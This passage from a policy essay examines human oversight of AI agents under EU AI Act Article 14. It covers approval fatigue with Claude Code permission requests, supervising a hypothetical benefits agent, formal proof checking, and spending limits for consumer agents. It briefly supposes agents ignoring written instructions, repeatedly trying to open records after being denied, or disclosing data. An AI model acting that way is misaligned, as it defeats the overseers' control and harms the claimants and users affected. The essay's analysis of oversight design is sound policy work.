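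That is a reasonable reading, though not an obvious one. Article 14(4) speaks of disregarding or reversing output "in any particular situation", and a limit set in advance does not let the officer reverse a particular decision later unless the agent pauses for her. So much depends on when the agent must hand over to her. If she tells it to stop whenever it is unsure, she also relies on it to recognise when it should be unsure.

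Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an agency could produce agendas and inspection records for show, and they warn that a person without the time, tools or support for the work will fail at it. They distinguish answering for a result from deserving blame for it. Even an officer who had done everything properly would owe the claimant an explanation, and the provider would have to answer if its agent ignored a sound agenda. This would give the claimant someone to question without making the officer a scapegoat, but it does not settle who pays.

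They think the record of deployed agents indicates that current systems do not meet the proposal's requirements. If a high-risk use needs anticipatory oversight and an agent cannot support it, they say, organisations should wait. In that case, the benefits agency could not make the agent acceptable by training its officers.

### How people respond to permission requests

Asking the user to approve each step may not keep her in control, even though it seems the simplest way to do so. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

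That figure alone does not prove that people review requests carelessly. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and if 3% were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Measuring how carefully people read requests would require planting harmful ones.

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code proceed without asking for approval of each action about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, though The Decoder reads the same study as showing that they do not intervene much more. Experienced users may be learning where to look, or getting used to an agent that seldom causes trouble. People who were unhappy with it probably stopped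 before their 750th session, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

Anthropic has now made auto mode, in which Claude Code works without asking the user to approve each step, the default on several of its plans. Anthropic found that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. A law that required a person to approve every step could therefore have made programming with Claude Code less safe. A caseworker asked to approve a database query would probably do no better than Claude Code users, many of whom can at least read the commands they are approving.

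People might pay more attention to an agent's requests if it made fewer of them. Suppose the benefits agent takes 200 steps a day and the officer needs two minutes to consider each one properly. Reviewing them all would take her 6 hours and 40 minutes. If only six steps would be hard to undo, and the agent asks only about those, she needs 12 minutes. The saving depends on someone having correctly identified the six.

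### What a minimum could still cover

An officer who supervises an agent needs to know which records it can open, whom it can write to, and which actions it can take without asking her. This knowledge should stay accurate longer than knowledge of error rates, which may change whenever the provider retrains the model. She also has to consider permissions together, because an agent that can both read medical records and send email might disclose a diagnosis, while an agent with only one of those permissions will not.

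Deciding which actions are reversible takes more knowledge of welfare benefits than of software. The agency can restart a stopped payment with one click, but by then the claimant may have missed her rent and lost her flat. An officer who has seen this happen will treat stopping a payment as irreversible.

She should also know when to stop the agent and what stopping it would leave unfinished. Warning signs might include a sudden rise in refusals, messages to people unconnected with a case, or repeated attempts to open records after being denied access. Stopping can also do harm. If the agent has closed an old claim but not yet opened its replacement, the claimant may receive nothing. Article 14(4) calls for a halt "in a safe state", so the provider would have to tell the agency what that state is and how to reach it.

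Finally, she needs to know where to get an independent check. A payslip obtained directly from the employer, or a colleague who has not seen the agent's conclusion, is more independent than a different AI model, which may share the agent's mistakes. Asking the agent whether it was right does not count as an independent check.

An exam could test these abilities in a simulation. Suppose the examiners give the officer the records of 300 invented claims. The agent has closed 30 of them because it treated five days' silence as a refusal to cooperate, even when the claimant was in hospital. Each closure follows the written rules. The officer must spot the pattern and change the agent's instructions, and the examiners then run the simulation again. She passes if wrongful closures fall below five and the agent still catches most of the fraud.

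Baum and colleagues similarly suggest trying out an agenda in simulated runs before the agent starts real work. They also list open questions, including how people write such instructions in practice and how many records they can inspect before losing concentration. So the content of a minimum for agents is fairly easy to describe, but legislators would have even less evidence for choosing a pass mark than they have for fraud scores.

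### Relying on work that nobody can follow

Some results are safe to rely on even when no human has followed the reasoning. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks whether every step follows from accepted axioms or earlier steps. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem is proved, even though an AI model may have written it in thousands of lines that nobody finds illuminating.

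The mathematician still has to understand the statement of the theorem. If she leaves out a condition or defines a term wrongly, the computer may certify a valid proof of something she did not mean. But she can read a one-page statement far more easily than a thousand-page proof. At a minimum, she needs to know exactly what the computer has checked, and she can know this no matter how much better than her the AI becomes at mathematics.

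The quality of the check matters more as the work gets harder to follow. Suppose an agent gets half of its long tasks right. If the check accepts all correct work and rejects all incorrect work, the user can rely on everything that passes. If it also accepts one in ten wrong results, then for every 100 attempts it passes 50 right results and 5 wrong ones, so about 9% of what the user accepts is wrong. If it accepts three in ten wrong results, the share rises to 23%.

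Most high-stakes decisions have no check of this quality. One reason is that nobody has written down the right answer precisely enough for a computer to test. Doctors can disagree about whether an operation is necessary even when they agree on the facts. Another is that the facts come from outside the system. A computer can confirm that an agent applied the benefits rules correctly to a payslip, but the payslip may be forged. Some outcomes, such as a patient's recovery or a prisoner's return to crime, do eventually become known, but often too late to help the person affected.

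Some parts of a decision can be checked well even if the whole decision cannot. A computer can recalculate a benefit payment or check whether a name matches a bank account. An agency should automate those checks so that its officers can concentrate on the rest, such as judging whether the claimant's explanation is believable.

Easy checking also affects which abilities improve fastest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results for training. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much, according to the paper. AI may therefore be improving fastest in the fields where users least need to understand it.

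For the remaining decisions, someone using a system that is better than she is resembles a patient choosing surgery. The patient does not have to know how to operate. The law requires the surgeon to be licensed, and it entitles the patient to hear what the operation involves, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are before she agrees. By analogy, most of the testing should fall on the agent and its provider, while the user needs to understand what she is authorising. That supports a modest minimum rather than an exam in the agent's subject. But no authority has yet licensed a general-purpose agent as medical boards license surgeons.

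### Private people who use agents

A woman who lets an agent manage her own money or medical appointments is not a deployer, so nobody has a deployer's duty to train her or supervise the agent's work. Article 14 may not cover her agent either, because AI agents are not necessarily high-risk systems under the Act, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out. If it doesn't, her protection depends on other laws and on what the provider chooses to build.

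OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that never gives an agent the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. The user sees the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the payment with her face or fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan in the United States can now use the system too (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Existing card protections still apply to eligible disputes, but a customer who approved a payment with her fingerprint may struggle to argue that she did not authorise it.

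OpenAI expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits they set on spending, categories and time, instead of approving each one. Users would then do roughly what Baum and colleagues recommend, but without an employer, a training budget or an inspector.

Legislators could require people to pass a test before using an agent. This would take a lot of time in total, because so many people might need the test. OpenAI says that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. If one in a hundred of them wanted an agent and the test took an hour, they would spend 12 million hours on it. An online test would also be easy to cheat on, since a candidate could ask an agent to take it for her.

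A provider can set a safe default for all its users. If an agent needs fresh approval to spend more than €200 a month, it can waste at most €200 a month without that approval, whether or not its owner understands language models. The payment system has to enforce the limit, because an agent may misread or ignore a written instruction. The drawback is inconvenience. Someone who wants her agent to secure a flat with a €900 deposit will have to approve the payment herself, and might lose the flat if she is asleep.

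A test makes more sense when the user wants a higher limit. Suppose that each year 2% of users lose a whole month's limit through their agent's mistakes, that a one-hour test would prevent half of those losses, and that an hour of a user's time is worth €15.

| Monthly limit | Average yearly loss per user | Loss the test prevents | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 | €4 | €2 | €15 |
| €2,000 | €40 | €20 | €15 |

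With these invented figures, the test wastes people's time at the lower limit and is barely worth having at the higher one. Five questions might do nearly as well as an hour. They could cover what the agent may buy without approval, which purchases she can cancel, and how to stop the agent. A day's delay before the higher limit takes effect would also give her time to reconsider.

The provider should not set the default alone, because it gains when people use its agent more. American banks were good at persuading customers to accept overdraft fees. A regulator could set the maximum default and forbid providers from pressing users to raise it. Shops also set their own limits, sometimes for commercial reasons. Steele reports that Amazon almost immediately moved to block Meta's agent, Muse, from shopping on its site.

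A default is harder to set for health, because a harmful message or a cancelled appointment may cost nothing and so escape a spending limit. The agent could instead have to ask before it changes a medical appointment, alters an order for medicine or sends health information to anyone new. People might read these requests if there are few of them. But no permission setting protects the woman who asks about her chest pain and believes the answer, because the agent has taken no action that a setting could block. She would need the provider to have tested the agent's advice on users, as Willis's method would require.
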